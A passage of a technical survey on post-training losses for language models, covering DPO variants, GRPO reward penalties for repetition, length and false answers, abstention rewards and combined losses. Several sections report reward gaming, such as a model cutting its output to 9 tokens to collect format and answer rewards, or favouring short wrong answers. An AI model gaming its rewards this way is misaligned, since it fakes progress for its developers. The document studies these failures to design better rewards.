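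Using the correct answers to choose BCT's targets made the models less likely to reject good suggestions, but also less likely to resist bad ones, so it didn't make BCT selective. These are small models giving one-letter answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long conversations. A test that contains only wrong suggestions, like the one Irpan and colleagues used, could not have revealed this tradeoff.

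### Faults that a loss can locate

Whether to weight individual tokens depends on whether a small edit would remove the fault. If it would, training on the edited pair can help even without token weighting. Lai and colleagues found that minimal edits raised ordinary DPO's share of good replies from 84.1% to 86.8%, a gain of five replies out of 182, and TD-DPO's from 87.9% to 92.3%. A developer can therefore start by editing the pairs and keep the ordinary DPO loss.

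Sycophancy is only partly confined to specific passages. When GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic part of each of 503 short replies, the marked parts covered 43% of the text on average. In a long answer, sycophancy might be a single sentence of agreement or a wrong premise that shapes every paragraph. Reweighting would suit the single sentence, but a wrong premise would make almost all of the text differ between the two responses, so the weights would do little to single out particular passages.

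Excess length is harder to locate, because deleting any one of several repetitive paragraphs might fix it, so a loss that counts tokens suits it better. An answer that changes with the user's opinion may look reasonable by itself. The fault is visible only when that answer is compared with the answer to the same prompt without the opinion, and consistency training uses this comparison.

An unsupported claim is often easy to mark, since a false date or an invented reference takes up only a few words. But a model can also avoid false claims by declining to answer. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, and after training it answers 50 and gets 5 wrong. The error rate among its answers has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number of correct answers has also fallen, from 72 to 45. A loss that targets unsupported claims therefore needs some pairs in which the chosen response is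 a correct answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. The two responses in such a pair share almost no text, so the loss has to compare whole responses.

Token weights also don't turn one comparison into many. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, point out that most token-level variants of DPO still model a preference between complete responses and only distribute it differently over the tokens. In TD-DPO, for example, once the weighted gap for a pair is large enough, every token's gradient fades, including that of a faulty token that remains likely. Their alternative compares the two responses one position at a time:

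$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(y_{w,\le t}) - S(y_{l,\le t})\big)$$

where $S$ scores the latest token given the text before it. This gives every position its own comparison, but the label still comes from the whole pair. If a rejected response contains nine sound steps and one false claim, all ten count as the losing side. A developer who can point to the false claim has information that this loss doesn't use.

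## Penalising a fault in the GRPO reward

A developer can use GRPO to penalise a fault, such as a false claim, without marking the words that contain it. A detector, which may be a short program or a judge model, checks each finished response for the fault and returns a number. The developer subtracts a multiple of this number from the ordinary reward, or caps the reward of any response with the fault. GRPO then compares the adjusted rewards within each group, so a faulty response becomes less likely only if its adjusted reward is below the group's average.

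### The instruction-following reward in Jais 3

The instruction-following prompts in *Jais 3* carry up to five constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a given word. Before any cap applies, the reward is

$$R = s - 0.4\,P_{\text{rep}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{short}} - 0.1\,P_{\text{long}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{script}}$$

where $s$ is the fraction of constraints that the response satisfies. The penalties for repetition, shortness, length and the wrong script each range from 0 to 1.

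For the repetition penalty, the detector ignores any text that the model was asked to repeat. It measures how much one word dominates the rest of the text, how many word sequences repeat, how many sentences repeat and how well the text compresses, then squares the largest of the four measures. Squaring keeps the penalty small for mild repetition. A measure of 0.1 lowers the reward by only 0.004, while a measure of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 and lowers the reward by 0.1. A response that satisfies four of five constraints and has a repetition penalty of 0.25 therefore scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

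Subtraction alone would leave some very bad responses with good scores. A completely repetitive response that satisfied every constraint would score 0.6, more than a clean response that satisfied half of them. The developers therefore cap the reward for four severe failures, and use the lowest cap when more than one applies.

| Failure | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Degenerate repetition | −0.5 |
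| Answer cut off at the token limit | −0.25 |
| Substantial use of the wrong script | 0 |
| All constraints met, but the answer has less than a third of the expected minimum length | 0.2 |

A response that meets all five constraints but counts as degenerate repetition scores at most −0.5. The cap on very short answers keeps the model from earning a high reward by avoiding commas with one-word answers. If the length penalty were only subtracted, an answer at 30% of the expected minimum length would lose only 0.15 and still score 0.85.

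A severe cap can also weaken the pressure against milder cases of the same fault, because it lowers the group's mean reward. Suppose a group contains a perfect response, the mildly repetitive response that scored 0.70, a clean response that satisfies three of five constraints, and a degenerate one. With the cap, their rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.45, so the advantages are +0.55, +0.25, +0.15 and −0.95. Training makes the degenerate response much less likely but the mildly repetitive one more likely. Without the cap, the degenerate response would have scored 0.6, the mean would have been 0.725, and the mildly repetitive response would have had a slightly negative advantage.

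### Faults in the reasoning

The Jais 3 detectors check only the text after the reasoning. A model can therefore write the same paragraph ten times while reasoning and still receive the full reward if its answer is clean. Needlessly long reasoning and reasoning in the wrong language are not penalised either, as long as the model answers before the token limit.

If the reasoning loops until the token limit, the response has no answer and gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the cap of −0.25 for a response that runs out of tokens during its answer. The mathematics reward also gives 0 to an unfinished response, the same as to a wrong answer. A loop is therefore not penalised on a problem that no response in the group solves. Loops still became rarer in all six models during RLVR, perhaps because a looping response gets a lower reward than the others whenever another response in the group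 succeeds.

A reward that scores only the final answer can also lead a model to stop reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward depended only on the final label. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the model was rewarded for its output format and final answer. After about 24,000 training steps, its output fell to 9 tokens, just enough to earn both rewards. The reward dipped and then returned to its earlier level, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model had recovered.

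### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts a penalty

A penalty's weight has a consistent effect only if the rest of the calculation preserves it. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the weight. *Jais 3* avoids this by only subtracting the group's mean reward.

In the earlier example of four correct responses with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the repetitive one had an advantage of −0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into −1.73. A penalty of 0.002 instead of 0.2 would give the same result. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation, and this rescaling produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

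The same penalty has much less effect if the group also contains wrong answers. For rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation puts the repetitive correct response only 0.44 below the clean one, compared with 2.3 below the others in the group of four correct responses.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports keeping the division. It treats the division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt, and proves that training converges faster with it under certain assumptions. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division amplifies noise when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The second result matters more for a small penalty, because once every response is correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty.

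Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose a response earns one point for being correct and another for avoiding a fault. In a group of two, the totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 in the first case and −1 and +1 in the second. After division, the advantages in both cases are −0.71 and +0.71, so a response that earns both points gets no more reinforcement than one that earns only one.

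### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward before adding them. For response $i$ and reward $k$,

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover one group, and $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. A last step normalises the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the group with totals of 0 and 1, the advantages before this last step are −0.71 and +0.71. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, they are −1.41 and +1.41.

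GDPO applies the weights after normalisation, so whether a detector returns values up to 1 or up to 100 doesn't change the strength of the penalty, but the rarity of the fault in the group does. If one of 16 responses loops, its normalised loop score is −3.9, but if half of them loop, each looping response gets −1. The same weight therefore penalises a looping response almost four times as heavily in the first case.

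Liu and colleagues also suggest that GDPO can learn from groups in which all totals are equal. In their example, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights this doesn't work, because the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards that add up to the same total for every response. Unequal weights would leave a signal in favour of the more heavily weighted reward.

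In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the correct format. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO, subtracting the mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

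GDPO improved both measures, although on a 3-billion-parameter model its lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The scales of the two rewards may explain the 0% in the third row, which would otherwise count against the Jais 3 approach. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without normalisation the format reward had little influence. The *Jais 3* penalties are on a similar scale to the reward they modify, and a developer who only subtracts the mean has to keep them that way.

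A second experiment targeted programs that crash or fail to compile. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO to pass tests within a length limit, then repeated the training with an extra reward for code that runs. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. Many programs that would have crashed apparently now ran but gave wrong results. On two other benchmarks, the pass rate fell by 1.8 and 3.3 points. GDPO produced fewer such failures and fewer overlong responses than GRPO with the same three rewards on all four benchmarks, with nearly equal pass rates.

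### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Developers penalise length more often than any other fault in reasoning models. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same NVIDIA group, tested the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any response longer than a fixed limit. The limit was 4,000 tokens for the two DeepSeek models and 6,000 for Nemotron. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME-24 contains 30 harder ones.

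| Model | MATH, before and after | AIME-24, before and after | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.3%, 87.0% | 29.8%, 34.4% | 10,499, 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.6%, 94.2% | 55.4%, 55.6% | 7,747, 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B | 95.4%, 95.0% | 66.4%, 63.5% | 5,996, 2,735 |

The DeepSeek models' responses became less than a third as long, and their accuracy rose slightly. Nemotron, the strongest of the three models, lost almost three points on AIME-24. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for Nemotron. They recovered the lost accuracy by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model, but this increased the average response length to 3,237 tokens.

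Earlier attempts with a fixed limit had often lowered accuracy. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the prompts failed, mostly because they were too long, so those groups provided no signal. The successful recipe dropped groups with identical rewards and sampled new ones. It normalised advantages over the batch instead of the group and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, because the usual clipping had held back words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". With this recipe, more elaborate length penalties only traded accuracy against length.

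GRPO can also shorten responses without a length penalty. According to the derivation in *Cliff* (2026), GRPO favours longer responses when the correct ones in a group are longer than the wrong ones, and shorter responses when the correct ones are shorter. In reasoning models, the wrong ones are often longer. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, averaged 245 steps in correct AIME-24 solutions and 736 in wrong ones. A developer testing a length penalty therefore needs a comparison run that rewards only accuracy.

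### Making the length reward depend on a correct answer

A separate length reward gives credit for a short wrong answer, but the fixed limit in *DLER* does not. The table shows the total points for each kind of response when correctness and length count equally.

| Response | Fixed limit | Separate length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 2 | 2 |
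| Correct but too long | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When length is rewarded separately from correctness, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one and is much easier to produce. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B this way for *GDPO*, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps. The longest responses in each batch also grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

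The next table shows how often DeepSeek-R1-7B solved AIME problems and how often it went over 4,000 tokens.

| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

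Making the length reward depend on correctness raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but more responses exceeded the length limit. Some of the extra accuracy may come from longer reasoning. Lowering the weight of the separate length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long, whereas the weight had a steady effect once the reward depended on correctness. All four versions scored between 93% and 94% on the easier MATH problems, so a developer who tested only on those problems would have missed the loss of accuracy.

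### When a length penalty overshoots

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with several length rewards. Every run used GRPO with groups of 16 and ran for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows MATH-500 results at the end of training, except for the accuracy-only run, whose results are from step 1,000.

| Reward | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
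| Original model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Accuracy only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Penalty rising with length, all responses | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |

The penalty on all responses cut their length by 90% and made the model much worse at solving problems. On AIME 2025, it went from solving nine of the 30 problems to none. The model still seemed fine at step 400, when it solved 86.8% of MATH-500 with 3,279 tokens, but it got worse later as the penalty kept rewarding even shorter responses.

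Lee and colleagues attribute such collapses mainly to length signals on wrong answers. All eight runs with a continuous signal of this kind collapsed, compared with one of six without it. Even a weight of 0.01 was enough. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may explain this. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, so even a tiny weight produces a full-sized advantage. This advantage is bounded, although Lee and colleagues describe it as growing without limit. Its size is always 1 with two responses and can't exceed 3.9 with 16.

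A bigger problem with the explanation is that the formula printed for the tests of small weights contradicts it. The formula gives shorter wrong answers a lower reward, but they assume in their analysis that longer ones get the lower reward. If the printed formula is right, those runs pushed wrong answers to become longer, and the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the collapse. The second run in the table fits this reading, because it collapsed with that bonus alone. The experiments are good evidence against continuous length rewards in general, but weaker evidence that wrong answers caused the collapse.

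Even when only correct answers earn a reward, a length penalty can make some of them less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. The penalty reduces the correct responses' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response falls below the group's mean, so its advantage changes from +1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) avoids this by adding a brevity bonus to the full reward instead of subtracting a penalty. If the bonus is at most 0.3 and half the group is correct, the mean can't exceed 0.65, so every correct response has an advantage of at least +0.35 before any division by the group's standard deviation.

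Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, also gives the bonus only to correct answers, and adjusts it during training. It compares each answer's length with 85% of the recent average for correct answers, and reduces the weight of the bonus when accuracy falls by more than two points. The model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, about half as many as in the accuracy-only run. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and very few repeated runs, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

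### Penalties that start past a threshold

A threshold removes the incentive to keep shortening a response that is already short enough. In *Jais 3*, the length penalty normally starts at 1,200 words and rises with the square of the excess. An 1,800-word answer loses only 0.025. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) does not penalise lengths within a range around that of a human reply. Outside that range, the penalty rises in proportion to the deviation, up to 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the type of conversation.

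In Lee and colleagues' experiments, all-or-nothing length penalties with a threshold remained stable. But a model may not use all the length a threshold allows. In one *DLER* run that didn't filter out identical groups, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy prompts, which the model could answer briefly and which came to make up a large share of each batch.

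None of these rules identifies which part of a long response was unnecessary. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proposes concentrating the penalty on tokens that come after a reference length and that the model was uncertain about. This requires changing how GRPO assigns advantages to tokens, so it is no longer just a penalty in the reward.

### Rewarding "I don't know" over a false answer

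To reduce false answers without making the model refuse too often, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward levels: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a false answer. It compares this scheme with a binary reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer.

The abstention reward $a$ determines how confident the model should be before it answers. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Answering is the better choice when

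$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

so the threshold is 25% for $a = -0.5$, 50% for $a = 0$ and 75% for $a = 0.5$. With the binary reward, it's always worth guessing.

GRPO applies the same rule within each group. With $a = 0$, the mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of false ones, divided by the group size. An abstention therefore has a positive advantage if the group has more false answers than correct ones, and a negative advantage if it has fewer. The developer doesn't have to label which questions the model can answer.

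Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult. The last three rows use the three-level reward with different values of $a$.

| Training | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| $a = -0.5$ | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| $a = 0$ | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
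| $a = 0.5$ | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With $a = 0$, false answers fell by more than half and correct answers became more common than in the original model. The binary reward produced still more correct answers, so it is the fairer baseline. Compared with that run, the three-level reward produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer false ones. Averaged over four question sets, the loss of correct answers was larger, at 7.8 points, with a 28.9-point reduction in false answers.

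Raising $a$ further brought diminishing returns. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced false answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced false answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. The second increase would be worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Without retrieved documents, the binary reward raised false answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 57.2% and increased correct ones by only 2.7 points. The three-level reward reduced false answers to 16.3% and lowered correct ones slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%.

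On GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the abstention training didn't cover, the model abstained on only 2.7% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A version trained by SFT to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed abstained on 91.3% of the same test and got 2.4% right. Developers therefore need to count refusals on tasks outside the abstention training.

A fixed value of $a$ is the same for every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, instead sets the reward for refusing a question to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. Refusing therefore earns more on questions the model is more likely to get wrong. The method also adjusts this reward according to how often the model refuses across each batch. The reward can fall to −1 if the model refuses far too often, or rise to 1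 if it hardly ever refuses when it should.

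## Adding several losses in one training run

A penalty in the GRPO reward affects the model only through differences within a group. A developer who wants a term to act on every example can add it to the loss instead. With several losses, the optimiser minimises a weighted sum, and the gradients add up with the same weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k \mathcal{L}_k, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k \nabla \mathcal{L}_k$$

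The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and its length gives the steepness. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way. The weight $w_k$ therefore scales the gradient that one loss contributes to the step. It does not set a share of the model's behaviour. A sycophancy loss with a weight of 0.2 won't make a model 20% less sycophantic, and the loss may not fall at all.

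### When two gradients conflict

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The general loss has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the targeted loss has the gradient $(-0.8, 0.6)$, so both have length 1 but they disagree about the first parameter. With a weight of 1 on the general loss and $w$ on the targeted one, the combined gradient is $(1 - 0.8w,\ 0.6w)$. Multiplying it entry by entry with each loss's own gradient and adding up the results gives the change in that loss after a small step of size $\eta$:

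$$\text{general: } -\eta\,(1 - 0.8w), \qquad \text{targeted: } -\eta\,(w - 0.8)$$

| $w$ | Change in general loss | Change in targeted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $-0.6\eta$ | $+0.3\eta$ |
| 1.0 | $-0.2\eta$ | $-0.2\eta$ |
| 1.5 | $+0.2\eta$ | $-0.7\eta$ |

Both losses fall only if $w$ is between 0.8 and 1.25. At $w = 0.5$, the targeted loss rises despite its positive weight, because the general loss has more influence on the update to the first parameter. Even at $w = 1.0$, the general loss falls only a fifth as fast as it would alone.

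The range also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the targeted gradient were a tenth as long, $w$ would have to lie between 8 and 12.5. In a real run the lengths and directions change from batch to batch, and optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's update, so nobody can work out the range in advance. But a developer can record each loss separately and see whether any is rising.

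### DPO with an SFT term

The simplest addition to DPO is an SFT term on the chosen response, which counteracts the fall in likelihood that DPO can cause. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The researchers wanted Llama-2-70B-Chat to reason better. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and they paired correct solutions with wrong ones to get 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1. The table shows accuracy after one round of training. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

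| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the SFT term well, since the DPO runs with and without it used the same pairs. It also shows that running SFT before DPO doesn't give the same benefit as adding the term. The size of the benefit is less certain outside GSM8K. The combination beat SFT alone by about 45 problems out of 5,000 on MATH and beat SFT followed by DPO by about 15 questions out of 1,172 on ARC-Challenge, but either difference could be due to chance.

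The log-probabilities on GSM8K suggest why the two losses work well together. DPO alone made the correct solutions less likely. SFT alone made both correct and wrong solutions more likely, probably because they shared so much text. Training with both losses made the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Although both losses have a weight of 1, their effects on the chosen response differ in strength. DPO sums log-probabilities over the response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it starts by pushing up each token of the chosen response with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The SFT term averages over tokens, so in a 100-token response it pushes up each one with a strength of only 0.01. DPO's push weakens as the gap between the two responses grows, and once the gap passes 22, the SFT term has the stronger effect even though the weights are constant.

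Even a weak SFT term can matter from the start, because DPO's pushes on text that the two responses share nearly cancel.

Pang and colleagues generated their pairs with the model being trained, and they leave open whether the term would help with responses from other models. A falling likelihood also doesn't prove that a model needs the term. *AIPO* (2024) added it to a variant of DPO because the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair were falling, but the model was still improving.

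### Mixed Preference Optimization

In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added two losses to DPO after DPO alone had made InternVL2-8B, a model that reads images and text, repeat itself. After DPO training, 16.4% of the model's responses were gibberish or repetition from which a program could not extract an answer.

Their method, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), uses the loss

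$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The SFT term is the per-token average that Pang and colleagues used. The middle term, from a method called binary classifier optimization (BCO), scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\delta - \beta h(y_l)\big)$$

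Here $h$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since training began, and $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier values of $\beta h$. DPO compares the two responses with each other, while BCO compares each with this average.

BCO protects the chosen response only partly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-probability has fallen by 2 for the chosen response and by 12 for the rejected one. If the moving average $\delta$ is still 0, the chosen response's term in the BCO loss has risen from 0.69 to 0.80, which penalises the fall. But if $\delta$ has dropped to −0.7 along with the two responses, that term is only 0.47, lower than at the start of training. A slow decline of both responses can therefore go almost unpenalised. The SFT term has no moving average, so it rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely.

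Wang and colleagues tested every combination of the three losses on M3CoT, a benchmark of reasoning questions about images. They prompted each model both to answer directly and to write out its reasoning first.

| Losses | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| SFT | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| BCO | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| DPO and SFT | 76.4% | 78.9% |
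| BCO and SFT | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Adding the SFT term to DPO raised accuracy with reasoning by 6.2 points, and adding BCO instead raised it by 5.8. Once DPO had either one, adding the other raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Adding the SFT term to BCO made no difference, and BCO alone came within a point of the full method. Differences this small are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Wang and colleagues call the SFT term a key component for reasoning, which the results support mainly for ordinary DPO. With cDPO, a variant that allows for mislabelled pairs, adding the term lowered accuracy with reasoning from 76.8% to 74.2%.

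No combination is clearly best on the full training set of about three million pairs either. MPO scored higher than both DPO with SFT and BCO with SFT on two of eight benchmarks. One was MathVision, where MPO scored 25.7%, DPO with SFT 23.4% and BCO with SFT 18.8%. On the other six benchmarks, at least one of the simpler combinations matched or beat MPO.

The results for the fault itself are much clearer. Adding the SFT term to DPO cut the share of unusable responses from 16.4% to 0.4%, and MPO cut it to 0.3%. The SFT term therefore removed nearly all of them without any pairs chosen for repetition. Wang and colleagues don't report this share for BCO alone or for DPO with BCO, so it is unknown whether BCO could have done the same. When the SFT term's weight was 0.01 instead of 1, the model answered less accurately with reasoning than without it.

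All the pairs involved images, but the training also changed performance on text-only tasks. The average across 13 text-only benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 63.0, while the MMLU score fell from 73.2 to 71.0. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered MMLU to 71.8, so much of the drop may come from the data rather than the combination of losses.

### The combined loss in LFM2

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of preference losses that also combine a comparison between two responses with a separate score for each. Let $a_w = \beta h(y_w)/|y_w|$ and $a_l = \beta h(y_l)/|y_l|$, so that both are averages per token. With the example settings in the report, the loss is

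$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(a_w - a_l - 0.1\big) + 0.2\,\big(\sigma(a_w) - \sigma(a_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is length-normalised DPO with a margin of 0.1. Liquid AI describes the second as a possible anchor for the model's probabilities.

At the start of training, both terms push $a_w$ up and $a_l$ down. The first has a strength of 0.525 and the second, with a weight of 0.2, has a strength of 0.05, about a tenth as much. The second term's anchoring effect appears later. Suppose $a_w$ has fallen to −0.5 and $a_l$ to −2. The first term now pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally, at 0.198 each. The second pushes the chosen response up by 0.047 but the rejected one down by only 0.021, because $\sigma$ is flatter further from zero. The total upward push is about 12% stronger than the downward one, so the second term is a very mild anchor.

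The value of $\beta$ probably does more to limit drift. Liquid AI set it to 5.0, so $\beta$ times the gap reaches 5 when the gap is 1 per token. In the loss that caused vocabulary collapse for Li and colleagues, the gap has to be about 42 to reach the same product.

The LFM2 report presents the joint loss as one option, alongside length-normalised DPO and the second term alone. Its account of preference training doesn't state which models used which option or what each term added, so the results can't show whether the joint loss was better than length-normalised DPO.

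### Listing losses in TRL

A developer can try several of these combinations without writing new code. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, accepts a list of losses and a list of weights. Its documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, uses MPO as an example, with `loss_type=["sigmoid", "bco_pair", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[0.8, 0.2, 1.0]`, where "sigmoid" means ordinary DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "sigmoid" and "sft", each with a weight of 1.0, for the loss of Pang and colleagues.

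All the losses in the list train on the same preference dataset, so a developer can't apply one loss to general pairs and another only to pairs that contain a fault. The Liger kernel, an option that saves memory, works with only one loss at a time. The standard metrics combine the losses into a single total, which could hide a rise in a targeted loss. However, TRL records the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, so a developer can detect whether good responses are becoming less likely.

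FTPO isn't a built-in loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends adding a loss of this kind by subclassing the trainer and overriding its `compute_loss` function. That function is also a convenient place to record each loss separately.

### SFT and GRPO in one update

GRPO can also share an update with SFT. *CHORD*, a method from Alibaba, trains on example responses from a stronger model while GRPO trains on the model's own responses. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, give its basic loss as

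$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which introduces a rival method called Hybrid Post-Training, shows that the gradients of both losses have a common form:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{q}\;\hat A\;\nabla \pi_\theta$$

Here $\hat A$ is an advantage, $q$ is a probability that divides the gradient, and the first factor switches off unstable updates, as clipping does. SFT is the case where $\hat A = 1$ for every example and $q$ is the model's current probability.

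The two gradients can be added because they share this form, but the form doesn't determine how to weight them. The advantage in SFT is always 1, whereas GRPO loses its signal in more and more groups as the rewards within each group become identical. With a fixed $\mu$, SFT can therefore have a growing share of the influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested CHORD with $\mu$ fixed at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and with a schedule that lowered $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The schedule produced a higher reward than any fixed value. The best fixed value was 0.02, which was hardly better than GRPO alone. They argue that a fixed weight makes the model follow two styles of reasoning throughout training.

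The styles were indeed far apart. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 6,132 tokens on mathematics problems, while the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 659. To limit the disruption, a second version of CHORD multiplies the SFT loss for each token by

$$\phi = p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. The weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at both 1% and 99%. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it is undecided about. This version keeps $\mu$ at 0.1.

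The table compares results on mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition. For the row with separate stages, the researchers chose the SFT model that scored best on the test set.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 659 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1% | 8.5% | 45.8% | 1,423 |
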